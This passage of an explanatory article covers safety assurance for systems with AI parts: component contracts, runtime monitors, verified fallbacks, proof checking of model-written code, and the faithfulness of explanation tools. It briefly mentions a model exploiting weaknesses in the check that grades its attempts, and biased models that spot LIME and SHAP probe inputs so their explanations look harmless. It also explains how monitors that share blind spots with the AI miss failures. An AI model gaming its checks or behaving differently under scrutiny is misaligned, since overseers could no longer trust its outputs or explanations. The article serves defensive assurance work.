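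The researchers also replaced the original distance-estimating network with a simpler one to make the colour version easier to verify. In about ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with one of the original type and size. But the simpler network's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17.

These proofs cover only images that the drawing network can produce, and the researchers trained and checked that network only on simulated images. The finding that 4,677 cells are safe therefore applies only to the simulator until someone compares the network's images with recordings from the road.

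## Systems with a part that cannot be proven safe

A car's camera has a narrow task, so engineers can label images and count errors. But there is often no formal definition of a right answer for a language model that reads free text, and nobody knows the distribution of texts it will receive. Designers can still build a safe system around such a model if they design the other parts so that safety does not depend on it. They then have to prove that those other parts, which are usually far simpler, keep the system safe.

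Suppose a plant uses a language model to choose the reactor's target temperature. The model reads log entries such as "new catalyst, run this batch cooler" and outputs a number from 0 to 1. A controller adjusts the coolant to reach this target. The true temperature must stay below 0.8.

### Contracts between parts

A contract lists what a part assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees in return. Engineers verify each part against its contract with whichever technique suits it. They then check that every assumption is covered by another part's guarantee or by separate evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach because a faithful model of the complete system is generally too complex to build and verify.

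In the plant, engineers could put a limiter, a few lines of ordinary code, between the language model and the controller:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | – | Nothing | – |
| Limiter | Nothing | Target between 0.4 and 0.7 | Proof for every input |
| Sensor | Yearly calibration | Reading within 0.01 of the true temperature | Measurements |
| Controller | Target between 0.4 and 0.7, changing by at most 0.02 per minute | Reading never above 0.75 | Reachability analysis |

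The guarantees seem to form a complete chain:

target ≤ 0.7, so reading ≤ 0.75, so temperature ≤ 0.75 + 0.01 = 0.76

But the limiter's guarantee does not cover how fast the target changes. If the language model raises it from 0.4 to 0.7 in one step, the controller may overshoot and the reactor may exceed 0.8. Every proof in the table is still correct, but one of the assumptions behind the controller's guarantee is false, so the guarantee does not apply and the conclusion about the temperature no longer follows.

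Engineers can close this gap by making the limiter move the target by at most 0.02 per minute, so that the same rise takes 15 minutes. They can find the gap by comparing the columns of the table, whereas a test would reveal it only if the language model made a large jump. The assumption about the sensor is harder to guarantee because it depends on technicians calibrating the sensor. If they don't, and the sensor starts to read 0.05 too low, a reading of 0.75 means a true temperature of 0.80.

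Some parts can offer only a statistical guarantee. If part i breaks its guarantee with probability αᵢ, the chance that all n guarantees hold is:

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (α₁ + … + αₙ)

Even if their failures are related, ten parts that each keep their guarantee 99% of the time give a guarantee of at least 90% for the whole chain, which is far too low for most safety functions. Each αᵢ also applies only under the conditions in which engineers measured it, and Zheng and colleagues stress that engineers must keep track of these conditions when they combine the figures.

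A chain can also break when the numbers satisfy every contract but have the wrong meaning. If an operator writes "65" and means degrees Celsius, the language model might output 0.65, and the limiter will accept it. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar fault in vehicles. If the perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its list of objects, a planner can reason without error and still fail to account for that pedestrian. They want contracts to cover units, coordinates and the time for which a value is valid, and they want each part to report "unknown" when it cannot give a reliable answer. The next part then needs a safe response to "unknown", such as keeping the previous target.

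With the improved limiter, the plant is an example of what Adelard calls tolerance of AI behaviour, meaning that the system is safe whatever the AI outputs. Designers can achieve this with a cap in software or a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. The proof does not depend on the model, so it remains valid for new versions. This is a big practical advantage with language models, which developers replace often. But Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe in that position, so the developer still has to show that the AI is worth having.

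Fixed limits also fail when the safe range depends on the situation. If the new catalyst becomes unstable at 0.6, a target of 0.65 is dangerous but passes the limiter. The only record of the danger may be the log entry that the language model misread.

### Monitors and recovery actions

A runtime monitor might still notice the unstable catalyst, for instance because the pressure rises unusually fast. Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they observe:

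- **Environment monitors** check whether the AI is working in the conditions for which its developers designed it. This is easy for a temperature range but hard for "suitable lighting", so it may be simpler to install lamps and a light meter. Some detectors learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on them.
- **Health monitors** examine the AI's internal state, often through a confidence value. Adelard warns that such a value is not a probability and must not enter a reliability calculation. If a language model reports 99.9% confidence, engineers cannot use 10⁻³ as its failure rate.
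- **Behaviour monitors** compare the AI's outputs, or their effects on the plant, with fixed limits.

A behaviour monitor can be simple enough to prove correct, which makes it the best choice where a suitable limit exists. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses AI only in a sensor, not in the guards that supervise the system, because the guards need more assurance and machine learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify. Some AI outputs are too complex for a conventional monitor, though, and Adelard accepts that only another AI system may be able to check them.

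A system that detects a problem also needs a way to recover from it. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, a learned controller runs the process while a monitor checks that the conditions for safe operation still hold. If they don't, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. This design, like a shield for a reinforcement-learning agent, lets a capable but unproven part propose actions without giving it unconditional control.

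The simpler controller does not have to do the AI's job, since it can brake a truck or shut down a reactor instead. Adelard is less optimistic about fallbacks and expects most handovers to go to a human, because no conventional system can do the AI's task. Which view is right depends on whether the system can safely do less. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that cannot hover indefinitely when it loses its signal. It has to retrace its path and land without GPS, which is itself a demanding autonomous task, so the safety work centred on this return flight.

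The recovery also takes time, which reduces the range in which the process can run. Suppose the reaction can heat the reactor by 0.04 per minute and the emergency valve takes three minutes to open. A monitor that triggers at a reading of 0.66 keeps the temperature at or below 0.66 + 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.79. But the controller may bring the reading to 0.75 in normal operation, so this monitor would repeatedly stop the reactor unnecessarily. With a valve that opens in 30 seconds, the threshold can be 0.76, which is above the normal readings. Without a faster valve, the engineers have to lower the highest permitted target, and the plant loses some of the benefit of using AI.

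False alarms cause a similar problem. A monitor that checks once per second and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 checks will stop the plant almost once a day. Operators may then be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

Monitors cannot check liveness properties, or properties that depend on hidden physical states or on calculations that take too long. Adelard sees a similar difficulty with fully autonomous agents. If nobody can tell whether a planned series of actions is correct, the monitor can only react once the system starts to enter an unsafe state.

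### The failure arithmetic of a monitor

A dangerous failure occurs when the model fails and the monitor misses it:

P(dangerous failure) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model fails)

If the model fails once in 100 demands and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the probability of an undetected failure per demand is 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. This equals the strictest target that IEC 61508 allows for a function that acts on demand. The recovery action can also fail. If the emergency valve sticks once in 1,000 uses, the total probability of failure roughly doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

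The second probability in the formula is the monitor's miss rate when the model has already failed, which can be much higher than its overall miss rate. If the model and the monitor use the same camera, fog obscures the view for both. A second language model that checks the first may misread the same ambiguous log entry, since both were probably trained on much the same text. If such shared weaknesses raise the miss rate to one in 10, the result is 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻³, which is a hundred times worse.

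It takes few shared blind spots to do this. Let s be the share of the model's failures that the monitor can never detect, and suppose that it misses one in 1,000 of the rest. Its miss rate is then s + (1 − s) × 10⁻³:

| Failures the monitor can never detect | Miss rate | Dangerous failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10⁻³ |

Making the monitor better at catching the other failures hardly lowers the overall miss rate. In the last row, a monitor that missed only one in 10,000 of them would still have an overall miss rate of 10.0%. A different source of information, such as a pressure gauge in the reactor or a radar on the truck, would help more.

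Functional safety engineers know this problem from ordinary hardware. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) includes a factor for common-cause failures, the probability that a failure in one working channel affects all of them. Similarly, in computer security, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the miss rates of layers of defence multiply only if the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss one attack in 10 let through one in 1,000 if they are independent, but one in 10 if they all miss the same attacks.

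Using the formula may also save no testing. To support a miss rate of 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 failures of the model, all detected by the monitor. If the model fails once in 100 demands, collecting these failures takes about 300,000 demands. Testing the complete system directly for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ requires about the same number.

Testers can gather this evidence faster by injecting failures, such as feeding the monitor 3,000 dangerous targets. However, they can inject only failures they have thought of, and they are unlikely to have thought of a blind spot that the monitor shares with the AI. The calculation is much more convincing when engineers can prove that the monitor's logic is correct and that its sensors are separate from the AI's. In effect, the monitor is then the safety function, and each failure of the model is a demand on it. *Towards Identifying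 and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also treats diversity and defence in depth as ways to reduce the trust that a vehicle's learned components need.

### Checking each output

For some tasks, engineers can check an output before anyone uses it. Adelard's examples are simulating an AI-generated design and trying out a planned series of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. It is then acceptable for the AI to fail most of the time. If a language model needs 50 attempts to write a correct shutdown program, the 49 failed attempts only waste computing time, provided that the check rejects them.

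Zheng and colleagues call this process "propose-verify-refine". The language model writes a candidate program, and a verifier checks it against the specification. If the program keeps the reactor running at t = 0.805, the verifier returns that case as a counterexample, and the model uses it in the next attempt. The model doesn't need to be reliable, because the evidence that the program meets the specification comes from the verifier.

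But retrying makes errors in the check more dangerous. Suppose the model writes a correct program in one attempt out of 10, and the check accepts every correct program and one in 1,000 wrong ones. The share of wrong programs among those accepted is:

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.9%

If only one attempt in 100 is correct, this share rises to 9%. The real figure may be higher, since a model that receives feedback from the check may find a program that exploits the check's weakness. A test suite or a complex verifier with errors of its own is therefore a poor check on a model that can keep trying.

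A proof checker is much safer. The language model writes the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker verifies every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the checker can be small enough for people to examine closely.

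### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Anthropic's language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing (running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes).

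The researchers restated the expected outcome of existing fuzz tests as a property that the compiled program must satisfy for every input. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also patched bugs it found.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs that call these libraries exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing could not test all such inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, under a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Anthropic could not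 prove every target it attempted, and it also published the specifications of the unproven ones.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) disagree about the scale of the proofs, since the second mentions a billion lines of Rocq. Nobody could read either amount, but people only need to examine the specification, the model of the computer and the checker.

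Proving that safety software never crashes is valuable because a crashed program can't shut anything down. But a shutdown program that reads t = 0.9, wrongly outputs "keep running" and exits normally still satisfies this property. Such an error is a logic bug, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The engineers therefore need a separate proof of the shutdown rule.

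Another advantage of proving properties of compiled code is that nobody has to trust the compiler, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip presents a proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Engineers who want such a proof for their plant need an accurate model of the processor they will install.

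When proofs are easy to produce, the specification is the main weak point. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Language models can help with this too, but may introduce small errors. For example, if the requirement is to shut down at 0.8 or above and the model writes "t > 0.8", a proof may succeed for a program that keeps running at exactly 0.8.

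Gaps can remain even after experts have verified a system. The Ethereum Foundation reports that researchers found previously unknown gaps in the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. Verification reduces what people have to trust to a short list of components, but each component still needs scrutiny. Keles also complains that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

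Checking outputs works only where somebody can define a correct output. A program could check that every number in a language model's summary of plant data appears in the data, but not that the summary is complete, so a person who relies on the summary also relies on the model.

### Three systems that combine techniques

Contracts, monitors and output checks each depend on assumptions about the physical world. Engineers can test these assumptions by comparing the results of different techniques, and Farrell and colleagues describe three systems in which researchers have done this.

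**Grasping space debris.** A spacecraft with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper has to find a suitable place to grip a piece of debris, capture it and pull it closer without a collision. Researchers modelled the architecture of existing software for this task and wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with a precise logical meaning. Topics included the choice of gripping point, the force on the debris and the quality of the camera's three-dimensional data.

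The researchers used the Dafny verifier for proofs about the software and runtime monitors to check its behaviour in operation. The monitors detected faults injected in a simulation and on a physical test rig. The rig also showed that some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation conflicted with the limitations of the real hardware. Neither the proofs nor the simulation had revealed this conflict. Of the three cases, this one gives the best evidence that a physical experiment can expose a false assumption. The transfer from simulation to hardware remains an open problem.

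In one project, an underwater vehicle has to follow a pipe or cable and avoid obstacles. It has no GPS and only limited communication, and currents push it off course. A neural network divides its sonar images into regions, such as pipe and seabed. The team verified properties of the network and of parts of the closed loop, used simulations to validate their models, and recalculated the reachable states during operation to allow for disturbances.

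The team broke the main objective down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and added monitors and plans for faults and low battery. This approach is similar to a chain of contracts. Its weakest point is the vehicle's surroundings, because the sensors detect only part of them and the team knows their physics only roughly.

In a laboratory in Bristol, a robot called BERT 2 helps a person assemble a table. Before it lets go of a table leg, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure must be right. The researchers combined formal verification, simulated tests and experiments with the physical robot, and used the results of each technique to improve the models or requirements of the others.

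For example, if a proof showed that the robot never lets go too early but the robot dropped a leg in an experiment, the researchers would know that the model was wrong or the requirement was incomplete. Conversely, a sequence of events that a model checker finds can become a new test on the robot. Farrell and colleagues call this a corroborative approach and say the main open problem is extending it beyond narrowly defined tasks.

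Machine learning is central only to the underwater vehicle, and none of the three cases tests how well these methods work in a system that contains a language model. The cases do support combining techniques, because a physical experiment can reveal errors that a proof and a simulation share.

### How much confidence mixed evidence gives

Nobody has settled how to combine a proof, a test record and simulations into a single judgement. Zheng and colleagues argue that these kinds of evidence differ too much in strength to merge into one confidence score, and that engineers should instead state what each depends on. But a plant operator still has to decide whether to start the reactor, and IEC 61508 sets its target as a number.

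Suppose that engineers have proven the reactor safe, but only if their model of the process is right, and that they are 99% sure it is. If they assume the worst, that a wrong model means certain failure, they cannot claim a failure probability below 1%, even though the proof rules out failure when the model is right.

Now suppose the complete system also handles 1,000 representative demands without a failure. The worst-case reasoning of Salako and Muhammad applies here too. If p is the system's failure rate in case the model is wrong, the probability that the next demand fails is:

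0.01 · p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.99 + 0.01 · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰)

The worst value of p is about one in 1,000, which gives a failure probability of about 4 in a million. Without the proof, 1,000 tests with no failures would show only that the failure probability is below 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The two figures do not mean exactly the same thing, but proof and testing together clearly achieve far more than either alone.

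The calculation's weakness is its assumption that the engineers are 99% sure of their model. If they are only 90% sure, the result is ten times worse, and no experiment measures how sure they should be. The calculation therefore does not refute Zheng and colleagues. It shows that a single score can hide the judgement it mostly depends on, so engineers who use one should publish that judgement next to it.

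Agreement between techniques can also be misleading, for the same reason that monitors can be. If the proof and the simulation use the same model of an underwater current, an error in that model affects both, and their agreement is hardly more convincing than either result alone. In the corroborative approach, once researchers have corrected a simulation to match an experiment, the match is no longer independent evidence, and they need new experiments to test the corrected version.

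Designs are preferable when people can check their doubtful assumptions separately. An engineer who is unsure about a reactor's temperature sensor can compare it with a second instrument every month. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a language model will interpret next month's log entries correctly.

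## What explainability adds to verification and what it cannot replace

When engineers can neither prove a property nor run enough tests, they may try to find out how the model reaches its decisions. ISO/IEC's draft on verifying AI systems defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Explainability therefore depends on the audience, so a nurse may not understand a decision tree that an engineer can read easily.

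Explainability can affect verification in three ways. If people can read a model's logic, they can review it directly and notice requirements that nobody wrote down. If they can't read it, explanations of individual decisions may reveal that the model relies on the wrong information, which gives engineers a new property to check. And some operators and accident investigators need explanations for their own work, however strong the other evidence is.

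### Reading the model

The repaired decision tree for the reactor shuts down if t is at least 0.8 or p is above 0.6. An operator who reads this might object that at t = 0.75 the reactor is already dangerous from p = 0.5. No verifier could have raised this objection, because the specification left every decision below t = 0.8 open. The engineers can now add a property:

t ≥ 0.75 and p ≥ 0.5 imply f(t, p) = 1

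The tree breaks it at t = 0.75 and p = 0.55, so they have to change the tree.

Reading is much less reliable for finding faults in how rules interact. The first shutdown program had only four rules, and each looked reasonable, but together they failed on the sequence "high, missing, high". A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and few reviewers would think through them all. Readable logic therefore helps engineers most with writing the specification, and they still need a verifier to check the logic.

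### How explanations of an opaque model work

Engineers usually explain an opaque model after training, one decision at a time. The three common kinds of tool all assign each input a number for its influence on the output.

**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) compares the actual input with a reference input. It switches the values from the reference to the actual ones, one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. It then averages the changes for each value over all possible switching orders.

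Suppose the tree shuts the reactor down (output 1) at t = 0.9 and p = 0.7, but keeps it running (output 0) at the reference point, t = 0.5 and p = 0.3. Whichever input is moved first from its reference value to its actual value changes the output from 0 to 1, and moving the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5.

The result depends on the reference. With a reference of t = 0.5 and p = 0.65, the output is already 1 before any switch, so both inputs receive 0. In practice, SHAP tools average over many recorded inputs, so using different records can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

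**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates random variations of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) points out that LIME assumes the model is roughly linear near the input. The toy network max(0, 5t + p − 4) has a slope in t of 5 where its neuron is active and 0 where it is inactive. If the variations include both cases, LIME fits a slope between 0 and 5, which is wrong for both.

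**Saliency maps** show which pixels of an image matter most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in each input would change the output. For the toy network, the gradient at t = 0.9 and p = 0.3 is 5 for temperature and 1 for pressure. At t = 0.5 and p = 0.3 it is 0 for both, although a large rise in temperature would trigger a shutdown.

Integrated gradients, a more elaborate version, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference to the actual input. The neuron is active only on the last sixth of the line from t = 0 and p = 0 to t = 0.9 and p = 0.3. The method attributes 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75 to the temperature and 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05 to the pressure, which add up to the network's output of 0.8.

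Such numbers can be useful, but they don't prove anything about other inputs. With a single reference, the SHAP calculation above ran the tree on just four inputs. The explanation would be identical if the tree also had the tiny faulty square around t = 0.835 and p = 0.105, where it leaves an overheating reactor running.

### Whether the explanations match the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google (2018) showed that some popular methods fail even a very weak test of faithfulness. They reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned, so they replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps.

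The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of the network, changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however the weights were changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

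In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize the shuffled labels. These networks were more than 95% accurate on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned its shape. With integrated gradients, the sign of each pixel's influence changed, but the digit's outline remained visible, so a person could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

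*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies this result, finding that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task and the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails a sanity check on one task may therefore still be useful on another. But an engineer who relies on a saliency map needs to know whether the method works for their own network and images, and the 2018 tests cannot determine that.

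The underlying difficulty is that nobody knows the correct explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers evaluating such methods harder than inventing them, because there is no true attribution to compare with. Researchers get around this by checking whether explanations predict the effect of known changes, and recent results vary widely:

- *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models. On data about Californian house prices, both methods violated the faithfulness test in 6% of cases. On data about wine quality, with 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP violated it in 26% and LIME in 20%.
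- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model, using 100 pairs of inputs with a known difference. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying features that the researchers had inserted and 0.52 for those they had removed.

The wine result matters for plants because their sensor readings are often correlated too. If temperature and pressure nearly always rise together, the records contain little information about what the model does when only one of them rises. Tools that vary them separately therefore test the model on combinations that seldom occur.

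Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) lists attacks in which a biased model leads LIME and SHAP to produce harmless-looking explanations. The model can detect the artificial inputs these tools generate and treat them differently from real ones. An assessor should therefore not accept a supplier's SHAP plots as evidence about a model they cannot examine.

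### Explanations with a proof

A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of inputs that provably fixes the decision. If x is the actual input and S is the set, the condition is:

if x'ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S, then f(x') = f(x), for all x'

The set of all inputs always meets this condition, so researchers look for a set from which they can't remove anything. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard search, which takes three steps for the tree's decision to shut down at t = 0.9 and p = 0.3:

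1. Start with both values fixed.
2. Let the pressure vary. The verifier proves that the tree shuts down at t = 0.9 for every pressure, so the explanation does not need the pressure.
3. Let the temperature vary too. The verifier finds that the tree keeps running at t = 0.5 and p = 0.3, so the temperature has to stay.

The explanation is "t = 0.9". Some methods also relax the fixed values into ranges. Here the proof succeeds for every t ≥ 0.8, so that condition alone suffices for a shutdown, which matches the shutdown rule. For the tree as the algorithm first learned it, the range would have started at 0.81. An engineer could have found the fault from that number without having written the rule first.

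The three-neuron network is an even better example. It obeys the shutdown rule, but its output always equals t − 0.5, so it ignores the pressure. If it keeps the reactor running at t = 0.45 and p = 0.95, the formal explanation is that t = 0.45 fixes this decision whatever the pressure. Any operator who has seen the reactor become dangerous at high pressure will recognise that the decision should depend on pressure too.

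A decision can have several formal explanations. At t = 0.9 and p = 0.7, either value alone is enough for the tree to trigger a shutdown. If the search frees the pressure first, it returns the temperature as the explanation. If it frees the temperature first, it returns the pressure. A tool therefore cannot free inputs together just because it could free each one separately. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. It also distinguishes a minimal explanation, from which no input can be removed, from a minimum one, which has the fewest inputs possible. If high pressure triggered a shutdown only together with low coolant flow, "pressure and flow" would be minimal but not minimum, because "temperature" would be shorter.

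### How far formal explanations scale

The search needs roughly one proof per input, so it is easy with two sensors but slow with a thousand pixels. Bassan and colleagues speed it up by merging neurons that behave alike. They build the smaller network so that any set of inputs sufficient to determine its prediction is also sufficient for the original network, and they restore neurons only where the smaller network is too coarse. This cut the search time by 36% to 56%.

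They also checked how often two faster methods find a set of pixels that really fixes the decision. Both methods, Anchors and SIS, rely on random samples instead of proofs. The table gives the share of explanations that were sufficient, over 100 images, and the average time for each image:

| Method | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
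| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Search with proofs | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Anchors is designed only to find a rule that holds for most variations of an image, so the low shares do not make it a bad tool for exploring a model. But an engineer who treated one of its explanations as a guarantee would usually be wrong.

FAME, a tool by Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, uses the same kind of output bounds as the fastest network verifiers to free many pixels at once. For a small traffic-sign network, it found explanations averaging 322 features in 7 seconds, while the best earlier tool took 185 seconds and returned 338. On a deeper network for small photographs, the earlier tool ran out of time or memory. FAME finished, but took about 32 minutes per image in one configuration, and more than half of the 1,024 pixels remained in the explanation.

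Such explanations offer a narrow guarantee and are hard to use. In that last experiment, the pixels outside the explanation could change by only 2 of 255 brightness levels. The result is a more detailed form of local robustness, and it too holds only near one image. A person can also learn very little from a list of 600 pixels. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that formal explanations are often more than people can take in, and considers versions that are only probably sufficient.

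*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) instead uses concepts that people can name, and finds them with models trained on both images and text. An explanation such as "the wheels and the windscreen suffice" is far easier to judge than a list of pixels. However, it is only as good as the image-text model's recognition of wheels, and nobody has a formal definition of a wheel either.

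Formal explanations are therefore most useful for models with a few measured inputs. Engineers can often prove the important properties of these models directly, and the explanations help them discover properties they forgot.

### Turning a suspicion into a property

Suppose that the shutdown function also receives the time of day, and that most of the dangerous situations in the operators' records happened at night. Training may then produce a model that relies on the clock, which researchers call shortcut learning. Ordinary testing is poor at revealing this problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test data often contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. The model would then score well in tests, but it could miss dangerous situations during the day if the plant changed its shifts.

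A SHAP plot that gives the time of day a large influence would make an engineer suspicious. The engineer can then write the suspicion down as a property of two inputs:

f(t, p, h) = f(t, p, h'), for all t, p, h and h'

An unreliable explanation can still be useful if it leads to a reliable check. If a verifier finds two hours with different decisions at the same temperature and pressure, the engineer has an indisputable counterexample. If it proves that no such hours exist, the suspicion that the decision depends on the hour was wrong, and it no longer matters whether SHAP was faithful to the model.

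The same procedure works without a formal property. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the parts of recordings that best explained a classifier's decisions, had AI models describe them, and collected the descriptions that recurred. They found that one classifier used laughter to predict applause. Testers who know this can collect recordings of applause without laughter and measure how often the classifier fails on them.

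The absence of a suspicious explanation is much weaker evidence. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a model may consistently use a shortcut that some of its explanations don't show, and that many shortcuts are rare or appear in a different place in each image. In the experiments in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), conventional methods failed to expose shortcuts based on small image patches. Bacha and George found them by tracing decisions back to regions of particular training images. Engineers can thus use explanations to add properties to the specification, but not to show that the list of properties is complete.

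### Should high-stakes systems use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, while one that sometimes disagrees is wrong for some inputs, and users can't tell which. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, though the earthquake models showed that restricting a model can sometimes reduce its accuracy.

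Others hold that proven or measured behaviour matters more than understanding. The philosopher Alex John London argued this about medicine, also in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on its observed effects. By the same reasoning, a network that has passed a sufficiently large and representative test deserves more trust than a readable set of rules that nobody has tested.

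DAISY, the rule-based triage assistant, is close to what Rudin recommends. Researchers developed this proof of concept with clinicians and patients of a hospital trust in York and Scarborough. According to Farrell and colleagues, it suggests possible diagnoses, investigations, treatments and referrals. Its designers made its reasoning visible so that clinicians could compare it with their own.

This is an advantage in an emergency department. If DAISY recommends the wrong investigation, a doctor can find the rule responsible, and the hospital can correct it without retraining anything. With an opaque model, the doctor could only report that the recommendation was wrong.

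But nobody can tell from the rules how often DAISY would miss a heart attack. The clinicians who wrote them may not have thought of an unusual symptom, and other clinicians with the same training may not notice the omission. To support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the hospital would need to test DAISY on about 300 patients with heart attacks and find no misses, the same number as for a neural network. London's argument therefore also applies to readable systems.

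Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a neural network for detecting other aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The network's training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor stands on a triangular pylon, much like a cone. The network was part of an aircraft detection project by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, their second joint study of neural networks in aviation. The project's topics included the definition and role of explainability (EASA, 2021).

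One photograph of a cone is enough to show that the answer was wrong. The explanation is valuable because it suggests where else the network may fail. If the triangular shape is responsible, tents and pointed roofs could cause false alarms too, and a helicopter with a different pylon might go undetected. The pylon's role is only a plausible hypothesis until testers check it by covering the pylon in photographs of the R66 and adding pictures of cones and tents.

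The failure rate alone might not have revealed the problem, because cones may be rare in the test images but stand beside some runways all day. This is a reason not to rely on measured behaviour without examining its causes.

A readable model would not necessarily have avoided the mistake. A helicopter is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian. Some interpretable image models compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and display the match. Such a model could have displayed the cone next to the pylon, making the cause obvious, but it could still have raised the false alarm.

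For safety functions with a few measured inputs, Rudin has the better argument, even now that verifiers can handle small networks. A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, but a person reading the formula t − 0.5 can notice that it leaves out pressure. For functions that use cameras, developers have no readable alternative that solves the specification problem, so the case for safety has to rest on measured behaviour and the design of the rest of the system. Explanations then help testers decide what to measure.

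### When people need the explanation itself

Some users need to know the reasons for an AI system's output to do their work. The joint study by EASA and Daedalean concerned systems that assist a pilot, and Aviation Week reports that it found that pilots need more insight into the system's output during flight. DAISY's clinicians are in a similar position because they make the final decision.

A requirement to explain can become a property like any other. Suppose that the shutdown function displays a reason with each shutdown. One requirement might be:

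if the displayed reason is "temperature", then t ≥ 0.8, for all t and p

A verifier can check the reason given for an output if the model is a tree or a small network. If the reason comes from LIME or SHAP, engineers have to prove properties of the explanation tool as well as the model. Time also matters, because a pilot with ten seconds to avoid another aircraft can't wait half an hour for a formal explanation.

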